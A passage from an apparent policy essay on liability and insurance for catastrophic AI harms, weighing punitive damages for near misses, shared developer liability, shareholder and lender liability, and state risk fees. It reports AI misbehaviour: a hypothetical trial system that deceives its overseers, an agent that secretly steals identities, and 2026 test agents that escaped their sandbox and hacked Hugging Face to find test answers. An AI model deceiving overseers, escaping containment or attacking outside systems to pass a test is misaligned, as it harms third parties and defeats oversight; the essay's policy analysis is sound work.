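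Suppose M is $10 million and F is 5. The clinical trial involved an agent, deception and arguably negligent monitoring, so the company would owe $20 million × 125, or $2.5 billion, which is close to Weil's figure. If the jury thought the monitoring was adequate, the company would owe $500 million. If all eight conditions applied, it would owe almost $8 trillion, which no company could pay.

A jury can more easily decide whether a system deceived its owners than whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2 or 0.02 percent. But lawmakers would have to make much the same judgment about risk when they chose M and F, and the penalty would be the same whether the deceptive model was weak or powerful. Hanson would combine the penalty with strict liability and compulsory insurance. A response also titled *Foom Liability* calls the idea a modest improvement on a pause in AI research, and would require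 the most ambitious developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion in damages.

Both proposals could pay victims far more than they lost. In Weil's example, each participant receives 201 times their loss, which might encourage lawyers to present every AI error as a near miss. Weil would put part of the money into an AI safety fund, and Hanson would send some of it to a much wider group. Several states, including Oregon, already take a share of punitive damages. If a fund took 90 percent, each participant would still receive $2.1 million, which is a strong reason to sue.

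### When few near misses reach court

A $2 billion award deters fully only if every risky deployment leads to a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, because most of the systems do no visible harm or the victims never learn what happened to them, the developer expects to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a risk with an expected harm of $2 billion. To deter fully, the court would have to award $20 billion in the one case that succeeds. This combines the two rules by dividing Weil's $2 billion by the chance of liability.

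Weil's formula can produce either sum, depending on how the court measures CT. At deployment, the system has a one-in-ten chance of causing $10 million of compensable harm, so the expected harm is $1 million. If the court uses that figure for CT, the participants' actual losses are ten times CT, and the formula awards them $20 billion. But Weil also says the court could estimate the compensable harm the system has actually done, which is $10 million. The formula then awards only $2 billion, a tenth of what full deterrence requires.

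Making near-miss cases easier to win would reduce the award needed. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill that would help. In its example, a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, the victims could hold the developer liable without proving that the developer had neglected a particular precaution, provided that the user and any company that had adapted the model were innocent. If changes like this meant that one in two risky deployments led to a successful suit, rather than one in ten, the necessary award would fall from $20 billion to $4 billion.

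A developer with $100 billion could pay a $20 billion award. But if the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, with the same 0.2 percent chance and one suit in ten deployments, the award would have to be $200 billion. The developer would go bankrupt after paying half of it, so it would be judgment-proof even for the near miss. According to Weil, if there are 1,000 near misses, or "warning shots", for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If there are only ten, Weil expects punitive damages to do little about the most extreme risks.

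The trillion-dollar example shows how much this ratio matters. The developer has $100 billion and would lose all of it in a catastrophe, so the near-miss awards have to account for the other $900 billion. The table assumes that care reduces near misses and catastrophes by the same proportion, and counts only near misses that lead to a successful suit.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Award needed for each | Developer can pay | Care | Risk of catastrophe |
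|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $0.69 billion | 1% |
| 1 | $900 billion | $100 billion | $1.39 billion | 0.5% |
| 5 | $180 billion | $100 billion | $2.48 billion | 0.17% |
| 9 | $100 billion | $100 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.1% |
| 20 | $45 billion | $45 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.1% |

The punitive damages increase care substantially even when the developer cannot pay them in full. With five near misses per catastrophe, it can pay only a little over half of each award, but it still spends more than three times as much on care as it would without them. Weil's pessimism is more justified for larger catastrophes. With ten near misses for every $10 trillion catastrophe, this developer would leave the risk at about 0.09 percent, nine times the best level.

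Penalties of this size could also stop reckless developers from outgrowing careful ones, as in the earlier growth model.

### What American courts allow

Under current law, most of these cases would fail before a jury considered how much to award. A judge first decides whether punitive damages are available, and they require malice or recklessness. Ramakrishnan describes the modern standard as conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk. Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove this against an AI company. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic, and thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it could not reduce the risk.

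Ramakrishnan's argument is strongest against a developer that knew about the danger. If its staff had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent, a jury might find that it consciously disregarded the risk. But the company in Weil's example probably believed that its system was safe, and a mistaken belief is usually only negligence. Punitive damages would reach companies like that one only if the law changed.

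Weil points out that state courts can drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and require a major change across all of tort law. A legislature could avoid some of that disruption by writing a rule only for AI. Weil sees another advantage in legislation, which is that it can settle the rule before the first accident. The damages a developer expects affect its decision whether to release a model, and courts may take years to create that expectation one case at a time.

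Legislation would not remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), a man bought a new car without knowing that BMW had repainted it. A jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. Alabama's highest court halved the punitive award, but the US Supreme Court still found it grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm, and what other penalties the law provided for similar conduct. Shapiro's *Constitutional Limits on Punitive Damages* recounts that Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, called these guideposts a "road to nowhere".

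The Court went further in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). It rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. At nine times, the trial participants would receive a total of $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5 percent of the $2 billion.

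The U.S. Supreme Court's earlier decision in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993) is more helpful to Weil. An oil and gas company had used a worthless deed to challenge another company's drilling rights, which it knew were valid. The actual damages were $19,000 and the punitive damages $10 million, more than 500 times as much. The Court upheld the award, partly because the scheme could have done far more harm if it had succeeded. Weil's proposal also depends on harm that could have happened but didn't.

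But TXO's scheme had threatened the company that sued it, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the case. This has been a problem since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a suit brought by the widow of a smoker who had died of lung cancer. A jury had awarded her about $800,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit. It also said that potential harm counts only if it threatened the plaintiff, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

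If the $1 trillion loss in Weil's example fell evenly on 340 million Americans, each would lose about $2,900. The 100 trial participants would together lose about $290,000, less than 3 percent of the harm they have already suffered. Almost all of the $2 billion is for danger to other people.

The participants could still tell the jury about that danger to show how reprehensible the company's conduct was. *Philip Morris USA v. Williams: A Confusing Distinction* calls it arguably contradictory to allow this while barring the jury from punishing the company for the danger. Jurors could hear that the company had risked a trillion-dollar catastrophe, but they could not add $2 billion to the award to punish it for that risk. Some large awards still survive. In *Williams*, Oregon's highest court upheld the $79.5 million award again on other grounds, and the Supreme Court let that decision stand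 in 2009.

A legislature might do better to create a civil penalty, payable to the state, for exposing the public to catastrophic risk. The state could then seek the $2 billion on behalf of everyone the company had endangered, and the limits on what a plaintiff may collect for harm to strangers would matter less. The penalty would have to satisfy the Constitution's separate ban on excessive fines. Public officials would also decide whether to sue, and they may be slower to act than lawyers working for a share of the award.

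### Insuring against punitive damages

Whether a developer can insure against these damages depends on the state. California and New York generally refuse to enforce insurance for punitive damages that a company incurs through its own misconduct, while many other states permit it. In *Northwestern National Casualty v. McNulty* (1962), a federal appeals court reasoned that a drunk driver whose insurer paid the punitive damages would escape punishment. Tennessee's highest court disagreed in *Lazenby v. Universal Underwriters* (1964). It doubted that banning the insurance would make people drive more carefully, and thought policyholders would expect their policies to cover punitive damages. Some large companies avoid the bans by buying separate policies from insurers in Bermuda.

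The argument for banning insurance against punitive damages assumes that the damages are a punishment. Weil's awards would apply without malice or recklessness, so there may be no wrongdoing to punish. Insured developers can still be deterred if the insurer sees how careful they are. With a one-in-ten chance of a $20 billion award, a fair premium would be $2 billion, the same as the expected harm. The developer would have to pay it before releasing the system, and could lower it by making the system safer.

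A ban would also weaken the compulsory insurance that Weil and Hanson both want. Suppose a start-up with $50 million deployed the clinical trial system with insurance that covered only compensation. The insurer would have at most $10 million at stake, and the start-up could lose no more than its $50 million, however large the punitive award. If the policy also covered punitive damages, the insurer would have a much stronger reason to inspect the system. But few insurers would sell such a policy, since they now offer little cover for AI risks.

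### Catastrophes that give no warning

Weil accepts that the proposal fails for catastrophes that are unlikely to produce near misses. The first person to build a biological weapon with a model's help might succeed. A misaligned system might behave well until people could no longer stop it. Weil suggests that the clinical trial system may have revealed its fault early because it had narrow goals, a short time horizon or a poor understanding of its situation. More capable models may not have those limitations, so near misses could become rarer as the possible catastrophes become larger.

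In 2024 Weil saw no strong reason to think that near misses would be rare. If such a reason emerged, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs. The AI agent incidents of 2026 show that some dangerous failures are discovered early, though they provide little evidence of how many remain hidden.

Trout also doubts that courts could identify which accidents warrant punitive damages. The clinical trial is an easy case, because an AI system that deceives its overseers could plausibly do so on a larger scale. The agent that steals identities is a harder case, because it might have a general tendency to break rules in pursuit of a goal, or it might only have copied a common type of fraud from its training data. The two explanations could justify very different awards, even though the injuries would look the same.

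Hanson's list of conditions would make these cases more predictable, but it covers only one kind of catastrophe. If a terrorist used an obedient chatbot to make a small amount of a pathogen, the chatbot would not have deceived its owners, changed its values or resisted control, so the damages would be low even though the incident was a near miss for a pandemic.

### Hiding small failures

Large awards for near misses give developers a reason to prevent lawsuits in ways that don't make a catastrophe less likely. Consider the developer with $100 billion that faces 20 near misses for every catastrophe. With the best level of care, it has a 2 percent chance of a near miss, so an award of $45 billion means expected damages of $900 million. Suppose it could halve that chance by spending $100 million on filters that catch small deceptions but would not stop a serious one. If the award stayed the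 same, the filters would reduce its expected damages by $450 million without changing the risk of catastrophe.

A court that knew about the filters would double the award to $90 billion, because each near miss would now represent twice as much catastrophic risk. The developer would then save nothing, which is how Weil's formula should work. But if the filters stopped three-quarters of the near misses, the award would have to rise to $180 billion. Because the developer could pay only $100 billion, its expected payment would fall from $900 million to $500 million. The judgment-proof problem would therefore make the filters worth buying even if the court calculated the award correctly.

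Developers may also avoid looking for dangers in their systems. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits already discourages companies from testing their products and disclosing the results, because evidence that a company knew about a risk can expose it to punitive damages. Weil's proposal could make this worse, since a developer's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be the plaintiffs' best evidence for a multibillion-dollar award.

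Weil would have the jury use the estimate a reasonable person would have made from the information the developer had or should have had. A developer therefore could not avoid punitive damages simply by refusing to run an obvious test. A developer that failed to investigate a new danger would be harder to hold liable, because plaintiffs would have to show what an investigation would have found. A court could add further damages for deliberate concealment, which would often satisfy the existing requirement of malice or recklessness.

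Ramakrishnan points out a similar problem with how developers release their models. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can keep records that show who used it for a cyberattack. If it publishes the model's parameters instead, victims may never prove which model the attacker used. Developers who fear lawsuits could therefore prefer the more dangerous form of release. Negligence would partly offset this incentive, because a developer that published a dangerous model without good reason would be more likely to lose in court. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability, which Weil prefers, would not offset it in this way.

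### Asking a jury for a tiny probability

Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the award depends directly on that number. Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk needs an estimate of the risk, at least implicitly, to decide which precautions are worth their cost. A jury would know more than a regulator writing rules in advance, because it would make its estimate after a particular system had failed in a particular way, with help from expert witnesses on both sides.

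Part of this advantage disappears under Weil's own rules. The jury must judge the risk as it appeared when the company deployed the system, and should not raise its estimate merely because the system later failed. Weil accepts that the failure may reveal what the company should have known. A jury could learn, for example, that a simple test would have exposed the deception. But jurors who have just heard from 100 injured people may find it hard to imagine how safe the system seemed beforehand.

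Weil told AXRP that juries don't need to be accurate, as long as their errors are not systematically too high or too low. That is hard to achieve when the estimates are very uncertain. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 0.2 percent, but half of juries put it at 0.02 percent and half at 2 percent. Their awards would be $200 million and $20 billion, averaging about $10 billion, or five times the correct award of $2 billion. A developer with only $1 billion would pay $600 million on average, less than a third of the correct award. The same errors would therefore make rich developers too cautious while leaving poor ones too reckless.

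Trout expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc, to vary widely, and to miss much of what developers and other experts know. Trout would rather have the government charge developers a fee based on surveys of experts, including the developers. A survey would average out some of the disagreement between experts and could cover every developer before an accident. A trial would produce better evidence about one system, because lawyers could question its engineers under oath.

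Trout also suspects that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research. In the clinical trial example, $50 million of legal work would save the company $1 billion if it persuaded the jury that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1 percent instead of 0.2 percent. In the trillion-dollar example, halving the actual risk costs $693 million. The developer also has to pay for safety before it releases the model, but needs the lawyers only if someone sues.

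## Making other firms, investors or the state cover the excess

Punitive damages do little when the developer has too few assets to pay them or when no near miss reaches court. In the trillion-dollar example, the developer with $100 billion would leave $900 billion unpaid. Lawmakers could make rival developers, shareholders, lenders or the state pay that excess. Victims would then receive more money, but the developer would become safer only if the new payer could influence it before the accident.

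### Rival developers

Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer cannot fully pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier developers should jointly pay the rest. Friedman calls this shared residual liability and models it on state insurance guaranty associations, which collect money from solvent insurers to pay the claims of an insolvent one. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI.

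Suppose five developers have $100 billion each, and one causes a $1 trillion catastrophe. It pays $100 billion, and the other four owe the remaining $900 billion but have only $400 billion. The victims receive $500 billion, five times what they would have received without the rule, and all five developers go bankrupt. A real pool could have more money. On the figures given earlier, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic have about $1.2 trillion between them. On paper, that would cover a $1 trillion catastrophe but only about an eighth of a $10 trillion one.

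The rule gives a developer no direct reason to take more care, because its own catastrophe would cost it $100 billion with or without the rule. It also gives the developer slightly less reason to protect its assets. If each of the four rivals has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, there is about a 4 percent chance that one of them will bankrupt the developer however careful it is, so its spending on care falls from $693 million to about $650 million.

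Any improvement must come from the rivals, each of which now has $100 billion at stake in the others' safety. Friedman expects them to monitor each other, share safety tools and agree on standards and outside audits. They might also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and charge careful members less.

Free-riding would limit this. Halving one developer's risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent costs $693 million and reduces each of the five developers' expected losses by $500 million. The developer and one rival would save $1 billion between them, so they could split the cost and both gain, and the other three would benefit without paying. Halving the risk again costs another $693 million but saves each developer only $250 million, so at least three would have to contribute, and each would prefer to leave it to the others. The table shows how far the risk falls as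 more developers share the cost of one developer's care.

| Developers sharing the cost | Care | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.69 billion | 1% |
| 2 | $1.39 billion | 0.5% |
| 3 | $1.79 billion | 0.33% |
| 5 | $2.30 billion | 0.2% |

To know what risks they were covering, rivals would also need to inspect each other's unreleased models and test results. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how American nuclear utilities do something similar through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body. INPO inspects plants and shares good practice. Utilities that belong to the industry's mutual insurer must join INPO, which makes free-riding harder. When one utility ignored its warnings, INPO reported the problem to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the chief executive and chief operating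 officer lost their jobs.

This shows that companies can discipline each other when one firm's accident would hurt them all. But nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, so they had little to fear from sharing their methods, and a strong regulator backed INPO. AI developers compete for the same customers, and shared liability may be too weak to overcome that competition. In the earlier race for a $500 billion market, each developer gained about $49 billion by cutting corners while its rival stayed careful. Shared liability would raise the value of a mutual promise of restraint from $1 billion to $2 billion for each developer, because each would also avoid liability for the other's catastrophe, but breaking that promise would still gain a developer about $49 billion.

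Cooperation on safety could also turn into collusion. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would be legal under antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. An exemption for audits and shared research would be fairly easy to defend. An exemption for agreements on release dates would do more to slow a race, but would also let developers keep better products off the market. Developers might even cooperate against victims. Engineers at rival firms would make the best expert witnesses, but if all developers had to pay for one company's catastrophe, those engineers would be testifying against their own employers' interests.

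The rule may treat careful developers unfairly. Suppose a catastrophe costs $300 billion, so the four rivals owe $200 billion. If the formula rates one rival half as risky as each of the others, it pays about $29 billion and the others pay about $57 billion each. But computing power, parameter count and revenue measure a developer's size better than its care. If the four were the same size, a formula based on those inputs would charge the careful one $50 billion, the same as the rest.

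In a $1 trillion catastrophe, every developer would lose everything whatever its rating, so careful firms would be no more likely to survive than the reckless one. Capping each firm's contribution would keep careful developers in business, but victims would receive less.

Under the simplest rule Friedman considers, the rivals would start paying only after the responsible developer has used up all its assets. Friedman worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, and suggests alternatives such as having the rivals contribute above a fixed amount. But if the rivals paid everything above $50 billion, the developer with $100 billion would have only $50 billion at stake, and in the trillion-dollar example it would take no care at all. To reduce this problem, Friedman would treat the rivals' money as a loan that the developer must repay.

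### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for nuclear accidents in the United States and shares it among several parties. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, and a cap on liability made investors more willing to finance them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts available after an accident at a large power plant.

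| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool | Up to about $158 million per reactor, $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to about $7.9 million more per reactor, $750 million in total |
| Anything above | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No set amount |

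Reactor owners pay a retrospective premium only after an accident. Under federal regulations (eCFR), an owner pays at most about $24.7 million per reactor in any year for one accident, so collecting the full amount would take seven years. Owners must show every year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit or government securities held in escrow. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf, take a claim on its property and suspend its licence. A shared liability rule for AI would need similar guarantees, since a developer could otherwise spend the money before a rival's catastrophe made it due.

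The system paid quickly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They covered living expenses and lost wages, and later settled a class action. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million then available from private insurers, so the retrospective premiums were not needed. They have never been used to cover a major disaster.

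Those premiums give the owner of a dangerous reactor little extra reason to be careful. The Congressional Research Service explains that the owners of all large reactors pay equal amounts. After a $10 billion accident, insurance would cover $500 million and every owner, including the one whose reactor failed, would pay $100 million per reactor, or about 1 percent of the excess. Reactor owners still have a strong reason to avoid accidents because they could lose an expensive plant, but an AI developer can cause a catastrophe without damaging its own equipment.

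The nuclear pool works partly because it has many members. Five AI developers would each have to promise $3 billion to raise $15 billion, and $180 billion to raise $900 billion. Insurance is also far cheaper for reactors. A single-reactor site pays about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million policy, or 0.22 percent of the limit, compared with the estimates of 6 to 10 percent for catastrophic AI risk.

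Trout wants to adapt this model to AI. Developers of frontier models would have to insure against "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability for these would be strict, exclusive and limited. It would be strict because developers are best placed to prevent such events. Exclusive liability means victims could sue only the developer, not the companies that used the model or supplied the computers. Trout argues that this reduces litigation and lets insurers concentrate their money on one policy, instead of holding some back for every other company that victims might sue.

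Trout gives reasons for a cap on liability. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a cap well above its assets, combined with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would increase the amount at stake. Without a cap, premiums might be so high that useful models never appeared. Trout also doubts that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less.

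This last claim depends on how care affects risk, which nobody has measured for AI. In the trillion-dollar example, the developer keeps taking more care as the amount it has at stake rises to the full $1 trillion. Discouraging activity may also be the right result, because a premium should stop the release of a model that is likely to do more harm than good.

Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because the public bears all the harm above the cap. Weil accepts that this might be tolerable for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make reactors safe. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so Weil wants developers, or their insurers, to bear the risk of the largest disasters. On this view, Price-Anderson makes sense only as a way to compensate victims.

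Weil and Trout are partly describing different developers. For a company with $100 billion, a $200 billion liability cap with insurance up to that amount can increase care if the insurer can observe how careful the company is. For a company with $400 billion under strict liability, the same cap halves what it can lose. In the trillion-dollar example, its spending on care would fall from $2.08 billion to $1.39 billion and the risk would double from 0.25 to 0.5 percent. Lawmakers could avoid this by capping the insurance that a developer must buy without capping what it owes. The policy limit would still cap the insurer's losses.

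Exclusive liability has a similar drawback. If a start-up with $50 million in assets supplies a model to a bank with $300 billion, victims could ordinarily try to show that the bank was negligent too. Under Trout's rule they could sue only the start-up, and the bank would have less reason to check the model before using it. The rule would therefore need to be paired with insurance large enough to replace the bank's assets as a source of compensation.

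Other countries add public money to their nuclear schemes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Paris Convention, an international agreement that provides at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries together. The paper also points out that an AI version would have to define which incidents qualify. Lawyers could argue for years over whether a model's advice caused an epidemic, whereas a damaged reactor is easy to identify.

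### Shareholders

Hansmann and Kraakman would end limited liability for torts and make shareholders pay what their company cannot, each in proportion to their holding. In their example, a hotel fire does $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. A wealthy investor with 5 percent of the shares would owe $10 million, even if the other owners had no money. They reject making that investor liable for the whole $200 million because, although this would give rich shareholders a stronger reason to watch the company, it would make shares much harder to trade.

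The rule also has to specify which shareholders owe the money, since many would sell as soon as they heard of a disaster. Hansmann and Kraakman would normally hold liable whoever owns the shares when victims file their claims. They would set an earlier date if managers already knew that claims were very likely, or if the company had dissolved. New investors could then buy shares without taking on the old claims.

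Making shareholders liable for the excess might raise more money for victims than any pool of developers. At its IPO price, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion and had about $200 billion in cash. If it caused a $1 trillion catastrophe and its cash went to the victims, its shareholders would owe the other $800 billion. Someone with $10,000 of shares would lose the $10,000 and owe about $5,300 more. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the same person would owe about $65,000. Hansmann and Kraakman thought that even a catastrophic judgment was unlikely to exceed a public company's value by more than five times, but $10 trillion is more than six times Anthropic's value.

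Shareholders who expected to pay for a catastrophe would want the company to take more care. Reducing the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would cost $2.3 billion and lower the shareholders' expected bill by $7.2 billion, so managers who served their shareholders well would spend the money. Managers who did not would feel little pressure from the share price, because $7.2 billion is half a percent of the company's value, and ordinary news can move the price by more than that in a day.

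Che and Spier think shareholder liability could even reduce care. Outside shareholders would demand a larger part of the company in return for the risk, which would leave its founder with a smaller stake to lose. They accept that the rule may help if those shareholders have enough control to insist on safety. Large funds might have that much control, but thousands of small shareholders would not.

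Collecting the money would also be difficult. Hansmann and Kraakman expected disputes over which courts had jurisdiction over distant shareholders, but thought a bankruptcy trustee could do most of the collecting, since trustees already collect debts from thousands of people. The law professors Janet Cooper Alexander and Joseph Grundfest challenged the proposal, and Hansmann and Kraakman replied to Alexander in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*. Selling shares to people whom American courts cannot reach remains an obvious way to escape liability.

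LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* proposes suing whoever controlled the company when it committed the wrongful act, whether or not they owned shares. This would usually take one lawsuit instead of thousands. It also fits AI better in one respect, because harm may appear years after a release, by which time the people who approved it may have sold their shares. At Anthropic, the rule might reach the founders, who control it through their special share. They could pay only a tiny part of a $1 trillion award, but they would risk losing their personal fortunes and have the power to delay a release.

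### Lenders

The usual argument for making lenders pay for harm their borrowers can't afford to cover is that lenders can refuse to finance a dangerous company or charge it more. Under the Superfund law of 1980, some American courts held banks liable for cleaning up their borrowers' pollution, and economists began to ask whether this would reduce pollution.

Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, found that making lenders liable could lead to more accidents. The lender charges higher interest to cover its expected liability, so the borrower has less left to lose. Che and Spier show this with their taxi owner, who borrows $300 and has $200 at stake under a secured loan. If the lender must pay whatever the victim cannot collect from the owner, it will ask for $389 back instead of $300, which leaves the owner with only $111 at stake. Reducing the chance of an accident by ten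 percentage points is then worth about $11 to the owner but costs $18, so the owner no longer makes the effort.

If a lender had to pay the $900 billion that the developer in the trillion-dollar example could not pay, the lender would in effect be the developer's insurer, so the results would match those of compulsory full insurance. The developer's care would fall slightly if the lender could not observe it, and would rise to the ideal level if the lender could observe it and set its interest rate accordingly.

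In *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, Boyer and Laffont find that making a bank fully liable for harm caused by a firm it finances works when the bank knows everything about the firm's activities. When the bank cannot see how much care the firm takes, full liability stops too many worthwhile projects and still often leaves care too low. Making the bank pay for only part of the harm can work better, but sometimes the share needed to produce enough care is so large that no bank will lend.

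Pitchford also found that partial liability was best and that an equivalent minimum equity requirement worked equally well. Lender liability, however, could give victims more. Replying to critics, Pitchford (2001) added that the perverse effect is weaker when creditors are wealthy and have bargaining power. A lender that can dictate the terms of a loan can demand safety tests as well as interest. But frontier developers have strong bargaining power as long as investors compete to fund them.

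Liable lenders may also rescue a company that ought to fail. *Environmental Risks: Should Banks Be Liable?* finds that banks that share liability are more willing to refinance the firm after an accident. Refinancing could help victims, but a developer that expects a rescue has less reason to fear bankruptcy.

A recent dispute suggests that lenders react strongly to the risk of being held liable. Japan had agreed to help finance $40 billion of small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. Nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026) reports that the project stalled because Japanese lenders feared they might have to pay for a meltdown. American officials assured them that they would not, but had not put this in writing. AI developers would probably face the same reluctance, and might instead raise money from shareholders or suppliers who were not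 liable. Even if lenders were liable, none could pay $900 billion, so they would be judgment-proof too.

### The state

The federal government can borrow trillions of dollars, as it did during COVID-19, and would probably help the victims of an AI catastrophe whatever the law said. It might also rescue a developer that the economy depended on. Expecting such help reduces care, an effect Trout calls "charity hazard". If the state will pay anyway, it can at least charge developers for the protection in advance.

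Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a compulsory scheme for anyone who trains a model above a set level of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The developer would pay a fee for each training run, and the state would cover the harm that private insurance could not. A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely those disasters were.

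The experts' answers can't be checked against the facts, since the disasters may never happen, so Trout would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group predicted that 15 percent of experts would put the chance of a certain disaster at 1 percent, and 30 percent did, everyone who gave that answer would earn a bonus.

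The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is 1 percent will usually expect that answer to be more common than the rest of the group expects. So giving that answer is their best way to earn the bonus, provided they think most of the others are being honest too.

Developers have a reason to lie, because a low estimate would reduce their fees. Trout suggests countering this with much larger bonuses, or by ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. But a developer whose answers didn't affect its own fee could exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees. Most of the experts would be independent, and the state would fine collusion and reward people who reported it. If most experts share the same mistaken belief, however, the method will pay them well for reporting it, because it can only reward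 honesty.

The estimates can help even if they are rough. Suppose the developer with $100 billion remains liable up to its assets, and the state charges it a fee for the other $900 billion of harm. The fee falls as the developer becomes safer. The table shows what happens if the state gets the fee wrong by a factor of ten.

| Fee | Care | Risk | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.69 billion | 1% | $10.7 billion |
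| A tenth of the correct fee | $1.3 billion | 0.53% | $6.6 billion |
| Correct | $3.0 billion | 0.1% | $4.0 billion |
| Ten times the correct fee | $5.2 billion | 0.01% | $5.3 billion |

Even a fee ten times too high or too low is better than none in this example, though an excessive fee would also stop developers from building some worthwhile models. But the fee works only if taking more care lowers it. Trout criticises the fees the government once charged nuclear plants for its protection because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, and so rewarded only building a smaller plant. Trout's own fee would depend on effective compute, which raises the same objection. A developer could lower the fee by training a smaller model, but not by testing a large one more thoroughly.

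To avoid this, the survey would have to rate each developer's safeguards, and the experts would need access to the developer's models and staff. Trout prefers a survey partly because it would cost less than inspections and would not require developers to reveal their secrets. For a similar reason, Weil doubts that a tax on AI risk is practical. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, but it is much harder to estimate how much a particular decision by an AI developer adds to the risk.

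Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a formula called quadratic financing that favours projects with many supporters. The state would add $12 million if four developers each gave $1 million to a project, but nothing if one developer gave $4 million alone. Developers would therefore have a reason to fund research that helps all of them, which each would otherwise leave to the others.

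A fee paid in advance is the only one of these remedies that still works when the harm is too large for anyone to pay. Rivals, shareholders and lenders take more care only if they expect someone to collect from them afterwards, and nobody could collect after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts or killed everyone. Trout accepts that the state is judgment-proof against extinction too. In such a case the fee is a tax on risk and provides no insurance, but the developer pays it before training the model, so the incentive does not depend on the state being able to pay later.

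Setting the tax for extinction risk would be much harder than the table suggests. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event was 5 percent, while a tenth of respondents put it at 25 percent or more. These estimates are for AI as a whole, but the tax would have to reflect the risk from a single training run. At the value Weil puts on extinction, a one-in-a-million chance adds $80 billion to the tax and a one-in-ten-million chance adds $8 billion. Most developers would struggle to pay $8 billion and could not pay $80 billion, so the choice between the two estimates would in practice decide whether the model could be trained. It is hard to see how any survey could tell such small risks apart.

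## The AI agent incidents of 2026, the bills that followed, and regulation as the alternative

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Google has since revealed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during tests in May. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of troubling behaviour by frontier models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

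Near misses therefore seem common enough to provide occasions for Weil's punitive damages. But a court can award them only if somebody sues, proves a harm the law recognises, and shows that the defendant is liable for it. The plaintiff also needs evidence that the same fault could have led to a catastrophe.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of a test, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. Once outside, the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. A later lawsuit alleges that about 700 agents took part, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

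Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff. California's computer crime law lets the owner of a hacked system claim compensation, and punitive damages if the defendant acted wilfully and with malice, oppression or fraud. But Hugging Face chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to release a full record of what the agents did and to provide $100 million of computing power for work on cybersecurity tools, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The $100 million is less than 0.1% of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March.

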